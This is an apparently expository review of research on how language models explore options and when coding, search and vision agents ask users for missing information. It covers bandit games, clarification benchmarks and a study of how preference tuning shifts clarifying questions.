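A model can reasonably start with an option called "Highest", since names are usually informative, but it should check whether the name is accurate. An assistant makes a similar mistake when it assumes that a user who mentions Portland means the one in Oregon. A model's exploration score with neutral names may therefore be a poor guide to how it explores when it has strong expectations, as it does in most real tasks. With only ten runs per condition, small differences in the table could be due to chance, but swapping the names changed the results for Qwen and OLMo too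 much for chance to explain.

### What reasoning improves

A player can explore by choosing at random or by deliberately choosing the options it knows least about. Psychologists call these *random* and *directed* exploration, and people use both. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with and without extended thinking, against data from people who had played the same games.

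In a ten-round game with two options, thinking raised the models' directed exploration to about the human level. In a 300-round game with four options, average payoffs drifted over time, so a player had to keep checking options that had been poor earlier, since one of them may have become the best. Thinking still helped in that game, but the models fell short of people, who had the lowest regret.

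A score on a bandit task reflects both how well a model collects evidence and how well it draws conclusions from it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using a game with four buttons. One button flashes red 90% of the time, and the others flash red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything for the presses, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one.

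Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A flashes red, its chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If it flashes green, its chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 6%. The researchers calculated that the best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased. The best way to collect information in this game therefore looks greedy, and a model that spread its presses evenly would do worse. An evaluator can't tell whether a model explores well just by counting how many options it tries.

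The best strategy finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study found it in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the losses from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose buttons less well than people did. Longer thinking alone doesn't seem to be enough to fix those choices, because gpt-oss-20b, the only model whose token use the researchers describe, already spent more tokens on choosing buttons than on the final answer.

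### Searching among thousands of options

Players of the video game Little Alchemy 2 start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to discover up to 720 elements. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) gave models 500 turns. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for people, 35 for GPT-4o and 25 for Llama 3.1 70B.

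The study examined two motives for choosing an element, which were uncertainty, calculated with a formula much like UCB1's bonus, and *empowerment*, the number of further discoveries an element makes possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. Both motives influenced the choices of people and o1, but empowerment had almost no influence on the other models' choices.

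To explain this, Pan and colleagues examined the layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Uncertainty and the model's choice were easiest to read in the first two layers, and empowerment only in layer 72 of 80. They infer that the model decides before it has processed empowerment, which is what they mean by "too fast". Their follow-up experiment is hard to reconcile with this, because switching off the internal feature most closely linked to empowerment made the model rely on empowerment even less. If the choice had been final by layer 1, a change in layer 72 couldn't have affected it. The success of o1 isn't conclusive evidence for their explanation either, because o1 differs from the other models in more than thinking time. It may also have memorized some of the game's recipes, which players have published online.

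Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, prevented that kind of recall by using generated data and by scrambling the names in real protein data. They ran newer models with extended reasoning off or at a minimum. Each model had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 four-letter codes, which stand for protein variants. The readings were noisy, so the model could use each measurement to test a new code or to re-test a promising one. The game rejected orders for the 93% of codes that were unusable. The best possible final pick scores 8.76 on both sets of data below:

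| Player | Re-tests, generated data | Final pick | Re-tests, protein data | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule changes one letter of its best code at a time and re-tests the best code a fixed number of times per round. The researchers chose that number after seeing which one worked best, so the rule had some advantage. Even so, the first three models clearly re-tested too much. On the protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different codes in 60 measurements. The three models still used half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests when the readings were exact, so noise wasn't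 the main reason.

A running summary of the readings, which GPT-4 had needed in 2024, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, as did a description of how the codes' values were related. But a list of untried codes reduced re-testing in all three models and, on the protein data, brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek most of the way to the scripted rule. These models had apparently run out of new codes to suggest. A bandit test can't detect this problem because it always supplies the list of options.

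Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault on the generated data. It tried many codes but often chose its winner based on one lucky reading. Karim and Keon replayed its games, using the last round to re-test its leading codes, but recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one.

### Yes/no questions that split the possibilities

A model can also explore by choosing which question to ask. If N answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits. A yes/no question that splits them in half leaves log₂ (N/2) bits, one bit less, whatever the reply. No other split gains more on average. With 40 cities, a question that separates 10 from the other 30 gains 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.81. Guessing a single city gains 0.17 bits on average.

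Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, built a game on this principle. A model has 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 largest cities, starting from 5.32 bits of uncertainty. A second model answers its questions, and a third crosses off the cities that each answer rules out. These are the results when the guessing model couldn't see the list of cities:

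| Model | Reasoning | Games won | Average turns | Bits per turn | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |

Reasoning helped the Qwen models greatly, though the two 30B rows are for separately trained versions of the model. Reasoning wasn't essential, since Llama won 81% of its games without it. When the models could see the remaining cities, nearly all won every game. The best needed 7.1 turns, compared with the five or six it would take to identify a city by halving the list perfectly each turn.

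Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's questions gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, enough to cut the list to one or two cities on average, but it named the right city only 8% of the time. The model couldn't see the list, so it may still have been considering many cities that weren't on it.

Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered but not asked. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions per turn and chose the best one only 19% of the time. This figure understates its judgment, because which question counts as best depends on the actual answer. With the list visible, the best question considered by the 30B model gained 1.40 bits on average. A yes/no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, so some of these questions must have been guesses that would have been lucky.

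The prompt tells the model to ask yes/no questions that each eliminate about half of the possibilities. Like QuestBench, the game tests whether a model can choose a good question, but not whether it would ask one without being told to.

### Is varied sampling curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language model agents explore only "stochastically". Developers often make a model explore by raising its *temperature*, which makes its output more random, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. These methods vary the model's output without improving its predictions about the world.

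The paper's definition of curiosity comes from reinforcement learning. Early designs rewarded an agent for observations it had failed to predict. This leads to the *noisy-TV problem*, in which an agent keeps watching static because static is unpredictable. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors, proposed instead rewarding *learning progress*, the rate at which prediction error falls. Suppose an agent's prediction error stays at 0.9 for the static and falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for an unfamiliar tool. A reward for error favors the static, but a reward for progress gives the agent 0.3 for the tool and nothing for the static.

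From this tradition, Amayuelas and colleagues derive five commitments. An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject somebody has given it, and the fifth applies only to open-ended work. They suggest a behavioral test for each of the first four:

| Commitment | What the agent must do | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Get a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
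| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | Compare its later errors with those of a copy that saw no results |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly because they should improve its predictions | Offer equally useful actions, see if it prefers the more informative one, and check that the preference disappears without the internal reward for learning |
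| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the original text has left its context | Clear the context but keep its stored memory, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

One example compares two agents studying a new material. The stochastic agent generates varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses and predicts what each experiment would show if each hypothesis were true. It then runs the most informative experiment, revises its hypotheses and uses the revised hypotheses to choose the next experiment. Training bonuses that are called "curiosity" but reward varied text don't meet this standard.

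Amayuelas and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that models already learn from whatever is in their context. They accept that this can meet the first two commitments, but argue that the model doesn't choose actions in order to learn and loses the improvement when the text leaves its context. The second objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that interaction isn't enough, and cite evidence that agents find information and then fail to act on it. The third is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They agree, but reply that the change happens between tasks, while curiosity requires it during a task.

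The reply about context is the weakest, because experiments can test whether a model acts to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that thinking models favor options they know less about, at least in a simple game. In the red-and-green game of Guiomar and colleagues, GPT-5 followed the evidence when it used extended reasoning, even though no button press earned anything, so "stochastic" is not a good description of that behavior. Without extended reasoning, it pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence.

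Fixed weights can't be the deciding factor either, because WorldLLM, the paper's own example of a system that meets the first four commitments, leaves its weights unchanged and keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language. Even UCB1, a one-line formula, arguably qualifies, and if it does, the definition has little to do with wanting to know. UCB1's averages predict payoffs, each result updates them, the bonus directs it to options it has tried less often, and its tallies don't depend on any context window.

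### What behavior can show

Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by a system's mechanism rather than its behavior. They recommend saying that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", rather than that it is absent, when outsiders can't inspect the mechanism. Passing their tests would show that a system behaves as the commitments require, but not what mechanism produces that behavior.

Evaluators who can reach a model only through a chat window can run most of these tests, but only part of the test for acting to learn. They can check whether the model prefers the more informative action, but they can't remove an internal reward for learning. The model may not have a separate reward of that kind.

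Randomness can also look like a preference for information. When Pan and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, their measure of uncertainty-driven exploration went up, even though temperature only adds randomness. A model that repeats its choices less will use neglected elements more often, even if it has no preference for them.

A modified bandit game would distinguish deliberate exploration from random choice. Suppose two options have the same average payoff so far, one after ten tries and the other after two. Over many copies of the game, a model that chooses at random will pick each about half the time, while one that explores deliberately will pick the less-tried option more often. A preference for risk could produce the same result, so some games should reveal both payoffs whichever option the model picks. In those games, choosing the less-tried option provides no extra information,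 so a model that still prefers it is seeking risk.

The evaluator could then repeat the original game with one round left. A model that explores only to earn more should stop preferring the uncertain option, because it can no longer use what it learns. If the preference remains, and the model can correctly state that this is the last round, that is some evidence of curiosity in the strict sense that Kidd and Hayden describe. The preference could also be a habit from training, and the evaluator can't distinguish the two from behavior alone.

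## Testing whether an agent seeks missing information during a task

An *agent* is a language model that works over many steps with tools such as search, files or code. A bandit game involves only choosing and learning, but an agent usually has a task to finish and discovers along the way that it is missing information. It can look the information up, ask the user, state an assumption and continue, or make an assumption without saying so.

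Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Add a button that exports our orders to a spreadsheet." The request doesn't specify a date format, but the program's existing code for exporting invoices writes dates as 2026-01-14. The request also doesn't say whether to include cancelled orders, and the agent can't find the answer in the files because it depends on what the user's accountant wants.

Suppose the agent would guess right 60% of the time for either gap. As in the Portland example, a right result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Searching the files subtracts 0.01. Suppose also that when the agent states its assumptions, the user notices half of the wrong ones, and that a corrected export is worth 0.7 because of the delay. Stating an assumption then yields 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.74 on average.

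| Response | Date format (in the files) | Cancelled orders (only the user knows) |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Ask the user | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| State an assumption | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Assume silently | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The best agent reads the invoice code and asks about the cancelled orders, for a total of 1.89 out of 2. Asking about both yields 1.80, and silently assuming both yields 1.20. An agent often can't tell in advance which gaps the files will fill, but it can search for both answers and then ask for the one it didn't find. This yields 1.88, because the extra search lowers the score by only 0.01.

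With these numbers, stating an assumption is better than asking once the guess is more than about 85% likely to be right. It is also better when the user is away. If the agent had to wait until morning for a reply and the penalty for asking were therefore 0.3, asking would yield only 0.70. But if the request were to delete old orders, the user's correction would come too late to help.

An agent that looks things up can mistake a hint for an answer. For example, the invoice export might leave out cancelled invoices, but the accountant could still want cancelled orders. *CodeScout* describes a system that explores the code before the task starts and rewrites a vague request as a detailed problem statement. This should work well for the date format. For the cancelled orders, the system could only write an assumption into the request, and the agent doing the work might think the user had said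 it.

### Removing a detail from a task that works

An evaluator starts with a task that agents can solve and that has an automatic check, such as a set of tests the finished code must pass. The evaluator then removes a detail the task needs and confirms that it can't be inferred from the remaining text and files. A user simulator is given the detail and reveals it only if the agent asks. The agent does the task in three conditions: with the full description, with the reduced description and no way to ask, and with the reduced description and questions allowed.

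The results show what share of the lost performance the agent recovers by asking, as in Toles and colleagues' trivia test. All three conditions are necessary. An evaluator needs the full task to tell whether the agent failed to ask or couldn't write the code, and needs the condition that rules out questions to tell whether the missing detail mattered.

Two further sets of tasks detect over-asking. In one, the description is complete, and in the other, the missing detail is in the files. An agent should ask no questions in either.

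The simulated user also needs careful design. In SWE-Interact, a test from Scale Labs, the simulated user starts with vague instructions and reveals more requirements as the session goes on. This resembles how developers often work, but an agent can learn the requirements without asking, as in InfoQuest. The simulated user in ICAE-Bench answers the agent's questions from hidden records of the requirements, which makes it easier to attribute what the agent learns to its questions.

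*HiL Bench* uses a score called Ask-F1 to penalize both missed gaps and unnecessary questions, which task success alone doesn't reveal. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps that its questions cover, so it is low if either is low. If a task has five gaps and an agent covers four of them with four of its ten questions, precision is 40%, recall is 80% and Ask-F1 is 53%. If it asks 50 questions and five of them cover the five gaps, recall is 100% but Ask-F1 is only 18%. The score gives every gap the same weight, though, so failing to ask about the cancelled orders would lower it no more than failing to ask about the color of the button.

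No leading model tested on *HiL Bench* recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information when it had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Some models were confidently wrong and did not detect that information was missing. Others detected their uncertainty but made the error anyway, and others asked questions too broad to be useful.

### Bug reports with information missing

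Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, report a much better result. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, with important context left out of the issue descriptions. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in OpenHands, an open system for coding agents.

In the main design, one agent explores the files and edits the code. A second agent reads the record of that work, and its only job is to decide whether information is missing. In the comparison, a single agent does both jobs.

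| Condition | Issues solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced issue, no questions | 54.8% | 0% |
| Reduced issue, single agent can ask | 61.2% | 40% |
| Reduced issue, second agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 91% |
| Full issue | 70.8% | 100% |

The figure without questions comes from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study. The figure for the full issue comes from a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, but the blog post gives it as 70.4%, which would make the recovery 94%.

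The second agent clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. The paper's abstract calls the single agent a "standard" setup, while the blog post labels it uncertainty-aware. If the single agent had the same instructions to watch for missing information, the 8.2-point difference comes from dividing the work or from the extra computing a second agent uses. Otherwise, some of the difference may come from the instructions.

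The blog post also gives enough detail to work out where the questions helped. The two-agent system asked questions on 344 of the 500 issues. On the 156 where it asked none, it solved 120, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121. On the other 344, it solved 227 (66%), compared with 153 (44%) for the agent that couldn't ask. The system therefore asked mostly on issues where the agent would otherwise have struggled.

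Edwards and Schuster take this as a sign of good calibration, since the system asked more questions on harder tasks. But a hard task isn't necessarily missing information, and an agent that asked whenever the code was complicated would produce much the same pattern. Giving the system the full issues and counting its questions again would distinguish the two explanations. If the system responds to missing information, it should then ask almost no questions.

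The system asked 3.06 questions per issue when it asked at all, or about 1,050 in total, and solved 73 more issues than the agent that couldn't ask. That is about 14 questions for each additional issue solved. With the Portland example's penalty of 0.1 per question, the questions would do more harm than good. Asking is worthwhile only if the burden of answering a question is less than about 7% of the value of a solved issue. For an issue that would take a developer an hour to fix, the limit is about four minutes per question, which seems like enough for most questions but not for one that requires consulting a colleague.

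Kimi K2.6, an open model, had the same 69.4% success rate as Claude in the two-agent system, but it asked questions on 87% of issues, with an average of 8.71 questions. That is roughly four times as many questions as Claude asked, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

The systems also asked questions at different stages. In a baseline that allowed interaction, 97.6% of the questions came early. Claude's two-agent system spread its questions over the early and middle stages, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. The blog post treats late questions as a sign that the agent noticed the gap only after committing to an approach. That is plausible, and a late answer can force the agent to discard finished code. But asking everything at the start isn't ideal either, because an agent that hasn't read the files will ask questions they would have answered, such as which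 date format to use.

### Three ways to fail at clarifying

An agent can also ask and learn nothing. *ClarEval*, which tests the questions themselves, starts with 750 short programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each one in three vague versions:

| Change | Original | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal removed | "Return the sum of all even numbers" in a list | "Write a function to process them" |
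| Constraint removed | Find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string | Find a palindrome using the given string |
| Term made vague | "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" | "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'" |

In *ClarEval*, a scripted user has a prepared answer for each missing detail. If a question doesn't match any of these answers, the user tells the agent to follow standard practice. The agents' instructions tell them to ask about anything ambiguous and not to guess, so *ClarEval* measures how well agents ask when told to, not whether they would ask on their own.

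The paper describes three kinds of failure. The most common when the agent had only one turn was *silent assumption*, in which the agent, for example, takes "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values and writes the code without saying so. The second is the *generic query*, such as "Can you provide more details?", which leaves the user to work out what the agent needs. The third is the *invented constraint*, such as "I will assume the data is sorted."

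That last sentence isn't as bad as the paper suggests, because it lets the user see what the agent assumed. By the calculation at the start of this section, it would score 0.74 instead of 0.60. An invented constraint is much worse when it appears only in the code, where it becomes a silent assumption.

The paper's main example is also debatable. When told to organize items by "id", GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to reach the same point. CodeLlama 70B sorted the items in ascending order without asking, which the paper counts as a failure. But the original problem, as printed in the paper, doesn't give a direction, and most programmers would take "sort" to mean ascending order. CodeLlama's code was therefore probably right, and the question about direction may have been unnecessary.

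In conversations of up to five turns, GPT-5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.1 obtained 93%. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, obtained only 40%. The efficiency measures count turns rather than questions, so GPT-5-Coder did well by putting several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one at a time. An agent that opened with 20 questions could get a perfect score as long as they covered the missing details. Real users may answer fewer questions than the scripted user does, like the people who answered only the first of an AI interviewer's questions.

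An agent's success rate without asking questions depends mostly on how much information the evaluator removed from the task, so results on the full and reduced tasks should always appear together. In *ClarEval*, GPT-4o's success rate without asking questions was 89.0% on the original problems and 8.9% on the vague ones. Failure on the vague problems was almost guaranteed, because nobody could infer from "process them" that the user wants the sum of the even numbers. On the reduced issues from SWE-bench Verified, an agent that couldn't ask still solved 54.8%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* therefore generalizes too far from the *ClarEval* result when it warns that guessing has "a 91% failure rate on ambiguous tasks."

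The paper also concludes that vague terms are the hardest kind of ambiguity, because GPT-4o solved 6.7% of those problems, compared with 9.8% and 10.4% for the other two kinds. These percentages match 11, 16 and 17 problems out of 164, which is the number of problems in HumanEval, the older coding test that supplied some of the problems. A difference of five or six problems could easily be chance. The conversations don't support the conclusion either. Five of the 11 agents recovered a larger share of the missing details for vague terms than for either other kind, and four recovered a smaller share.

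### When searching replaces asking

Search agents may be especially prone to skip asking the user for missing information, because they can always run another search. *InteractComp* (2025) found that search agents' scores on ambiguous questions stayed at around 6–14% while scores on a test with complete questions rose sevenfold.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when they meet an ambiguity in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. Their test, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. One question begins with an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games. Two games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the remaining steps depend on which one the user means. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue, with no sign of the error. If the agent asks instead, the simulated user remembers which award the game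 won, and another search identifies the game.

At each step the agent can search, ask or answer. Tao and colleagues compared nine models on 146 ambiguous steps that all of them had reached. They sorted each attempt by whether the model asked and, if it didn't, by whether it had made more than three searches before guessing:

| Model | How often it searched, then asked | Success after asking | Success after guessing, up to three searches | Success after guessing, more than three searches |
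|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 96.2% | 66.7% | 56.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.9% | 98.6% | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.8% | 97.8% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23.3% | 91.2% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 22.6% | 93.9% | 51.4% | 42.9% |
| Average of all nine | 32.4% | 93.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |

Eight of the nine models did worse when they guessed after many searches than after few. The researchers think a model that searches repeatedly has often already found several candidates but doesn't ask a question to resolve the uncertainty. If so, the model detects the gap in its information but fails to act on it, like the Gemma model that calculated the right bandit scores and then pressed another button.

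Across the nine models, about 56% of the 412 guesses made after few searches succeeded, compared with about 51% of the 462 made after many. This difference is small and could be due to chance. Models also probably search more when a step is difficult, and difficult steps have lower success rates anyway, so the gap isn't evidence that the extra searching did harm. It is safer to conclude that more searching didn't improve the guesses, as one would expect if the missing fact was in the user's memory and not on the web.

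The advantage of asking is far too large to be chance, but the test's design contributes to it. Every ambiguity has a prepared clue that singles out the right candidate, and the simulated user always has that clue available. Models also chose when to ask, so the steps on which they asked may have differed from the others. Tao and colleagues removed the search tool in one experiment and the ambiguity in another, but they didn't run the ambiguous questions with asking switched off, so we can't calculate how much of the lost performance asking recovered. Their results do show that most of the loss remained even when models could ask. Gemini answered 81.0% of the unambiguous questions and 40.8% of the ambiguous ones.

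These models asked much more often than the models that answered AmbigQA questions in a single turn, where ask rates were mostly below 3%. It probably helped that DiscoBench offered asking as one of three actions and that the search results could show the model two rival candidates. The models almost never asked before searching, which is sensible when a search requires nothing from the user.

Detection also depended on the kind of ambiguity. One question used an invented nickname for the Netherlands in place of "Land of Windmills". Models were often better at detecting factual errors like this, probably because the search results contradicted the question or came back empty. But when two real games fit the description, the first result looks like an answer. In Loewenstein's terms, a plausible result hides the information gap that a failed search would reveal.

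A prompt that warned about ambiguity and encouraged models to ask questions raised their average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%. But the share of questions they answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's share fell slightly. A question with three ambiguities needs three successful clarifications and several successful searches, so better detection alone may not be enough to produce a correct answer.

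### Asking the user to move something

An agent that looks through a camera may need the user to do something rather than supply a fact. If blocks hide an object, the agent can't identify it by reasoning, but the user can move the blocks. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that accept images on seven problems of this kind, including hidden objects, blurred photos and half-finished drawings.

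In the main version, the model chooses from a list that includes four possible answers, "I do not know" and one or more requests for help, such as moving the blocks. If it chooses a valid request, it sees a better image and chooses again. The researchers removed examples that the models could often identify from the first image. On the rest, the models averaged 17.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% when they saw a clear image from the start. For objects behind blocks, the figures were 8.2% and 98.3%.

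Press coverage reported that almost none of the models asked for the help they needed. The results support this for replies in the models' own words, where no model in the published table made a valid request more than 11% of the time. When given a list of options, some of the small models chose requests quite often, so De Min and colleagues tested whether they chose them because the requests were useful. They replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a drawing. InternVL3 8B then chose requests 90% less often, as it should. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose them more often, in 49% of cases instead of 37%, apparently to avoid "I do not know" rather than to ask for help.

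This check would also be useful in text-based tests. A coding agent could have access to two simulated users, one who knows the requirements and one who has told the agent they know nothing about them. If the agent questions both users equally often, it isn't asking in order to learn.

Average accuracy can also obscure which models needed help. GPT-5.2 identified 93.6% of the objects in one set of cropped photos without requesting anything. The researchers suspect that the photos were in its training data. Excluding this set, which the model didn't need help with, lowers its average accuracy from 24.8% to 13.3%.

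Hints such as "moving the occluding object might reveal what is behind it" raised the models' average accuracy to 25.8%, no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, the models kept requesting help until they ran out of steps, even if a clear image had already appeared.

Training two small models with reinforcement learning on two of the seven problems worked better. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a valid request for help earned less, and anything else earned 0. If a request earns 0.75, the model does best by answering when it is more than 75% sure and requesting help otherwise. This is the same kind of threshold as in the Portland example, where asking was worthwhile below 90%.

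| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| A request earns 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| A request earns 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |

When a request earned the same reward as a correct answer, Qwen gained nothing by risking an answer. It made 15.1 requests per task, and its accuracy on one set of videos fell to 5.4%, compared with 55.6% when a request earned 0.75. With the equal reward, the other model, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral 7B, made 3.7 requests per task and reached 40.7%, so an equal reward encourages excessive requests but doesn't always produce them. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* presents 37.4% and 38.6% as the two models' results, but both figures are Qwen's.

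Both models also improved on the five problems they hadn't trained on, which suggests that they learned something more general than when to ask about drawings. Some of the improvement may have a duller explanation. "I do not know" earned nothing in training, so the models had a reason to stop saying it and guess. Since the untrained models did worse than random choice, guessing alone could have raised their scores. Repeating the check with irrelevant requests after training would help show how much of the gain came from asking. (Later methods reward questions by what happens afterwards, whereas here a valid request earned its reward at once.)

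### From benchmarks to deployed agents

Products built around coding agents add their own instructions and tools, which can change how often the same model asks for missing information. Scale Labs found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have almost opposite tendencies, with Codex more open to asking. Instructions that helped one agent could make another worse. Evaluators should therefore measure how often a model asks in the particular product where it will be used.

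Scale Labs varied one instruction about whether agents should look up an answer or ask the user. The original version let agents skip a question if they believed the code contained the answer. In a stricter version, Scale Labs told them that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough." The stricter rule should stop an agent from treating the invoice export as evidence about cancelled orders. Taken literally, it could also make the agent ask about the date format. A better rule might let the agent rely on the code for conventions, such as formats and names, but not for decisions about what the user wants.

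It also helps to know whether an agent failed to obtain a requirement or obtained it and didn't use it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) scores obtaining and using requirements separately on 100 tasks that involve building software from scratch. The first score reflects how well the agent answers questions about the requirements once it has finished asking its own. The second is the share of tasks in which its software passes every test. The paper covers current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

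Developers can also count how often their agents stop to ask in real use, but this count isn't comparable to a benchmark's ask rate, because most benchmarks of this kind leave something out of every task, and nobody knows how many real sessions have missing information. If an agent asks in 50 of 1,000 sessions, it may have asked in every session with missing information or in only a tenth of them. A careless count would also include requests for permission to run a command, which seek authorization rather than missing information.

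Users' corrections can reveal some of the questions an agent failed to ask. When a user writes "I meant without the cancelled orders" after the work is done, the agent probably should have asked about those orders first. A reviewer could count these corrections in a sample of sessions, along with the questions whose answers were already in the files. If 40 sessions contain a useful question and 60 contain an avoidable correction, the agent asked in at most 40% of the sessions where it should have. The true share would be lower because users don't notice every wrong assumption, especially those the agent didn't state.

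## Why tuned models answer instead of asking

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), is an early attempt to trace missing questions back to training. It deals with *grounding acts*, the things people say to make sure they understand each other. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already clear, and an acknowledgment, such as "I see", signals understanding. Putting "OK" in front of a question can help tell the first two apart, because it sounds odd before a clarification ("OK, do you mean Maine?") but natural before a follow-up question ("OK, who else is on the call?").

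The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. Each time the supporter, teacher or fundraiser was about to speak, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in both the human's messages and GPT-3.5's. In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, rather like a mayor. The teacher asked whether the student meant head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility.

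| Share of messages | Follow-up questions: people | Follow-up questions: GPT-3.5 | Clarifications: people | Clarifications: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Fundraising | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The paper's main finding is that model messages were 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain a grounding act. The nine drops in its results (three acts in three settings) average about 73% but vary widely. In English lessons, for example, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. An acknowledgment counted only if the message contained nothing else, so "I understand" followed by advice did not count. The gap is clearest for clarifications, although people rarely clarified either.

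### What each stage of training changed

To find the source of the gap, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and saved ten versions during each. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The researchers measured how well each version agreed with the human supporters about when to use each grounding act.

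More supervised fine-tuning made no difference to agreement, but more DPO reduced it. The correlation between DPO training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgments. Some of this drop may be a statistical artifact, because DPO started from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement, and a score chosen for being the highest is usually partly due to luck.

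Those correlations concern the timing of grounding acts. Their frequency changed less consistently:

| Share of messages in emotional support | Follow-up questions | Clarifications | Acknowledgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
| Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% | 19.1% |

DPO made follow-up questions a fifth less common but roughly doubled clarifying questions. The number of messages with clarifying questions probably rose from about four to eight, so the increase could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that preference tuning makes a model ask at the wrong moments, weaker evidence that it reduces follow-up questions, and no evidence that it reduces clarifying questions.

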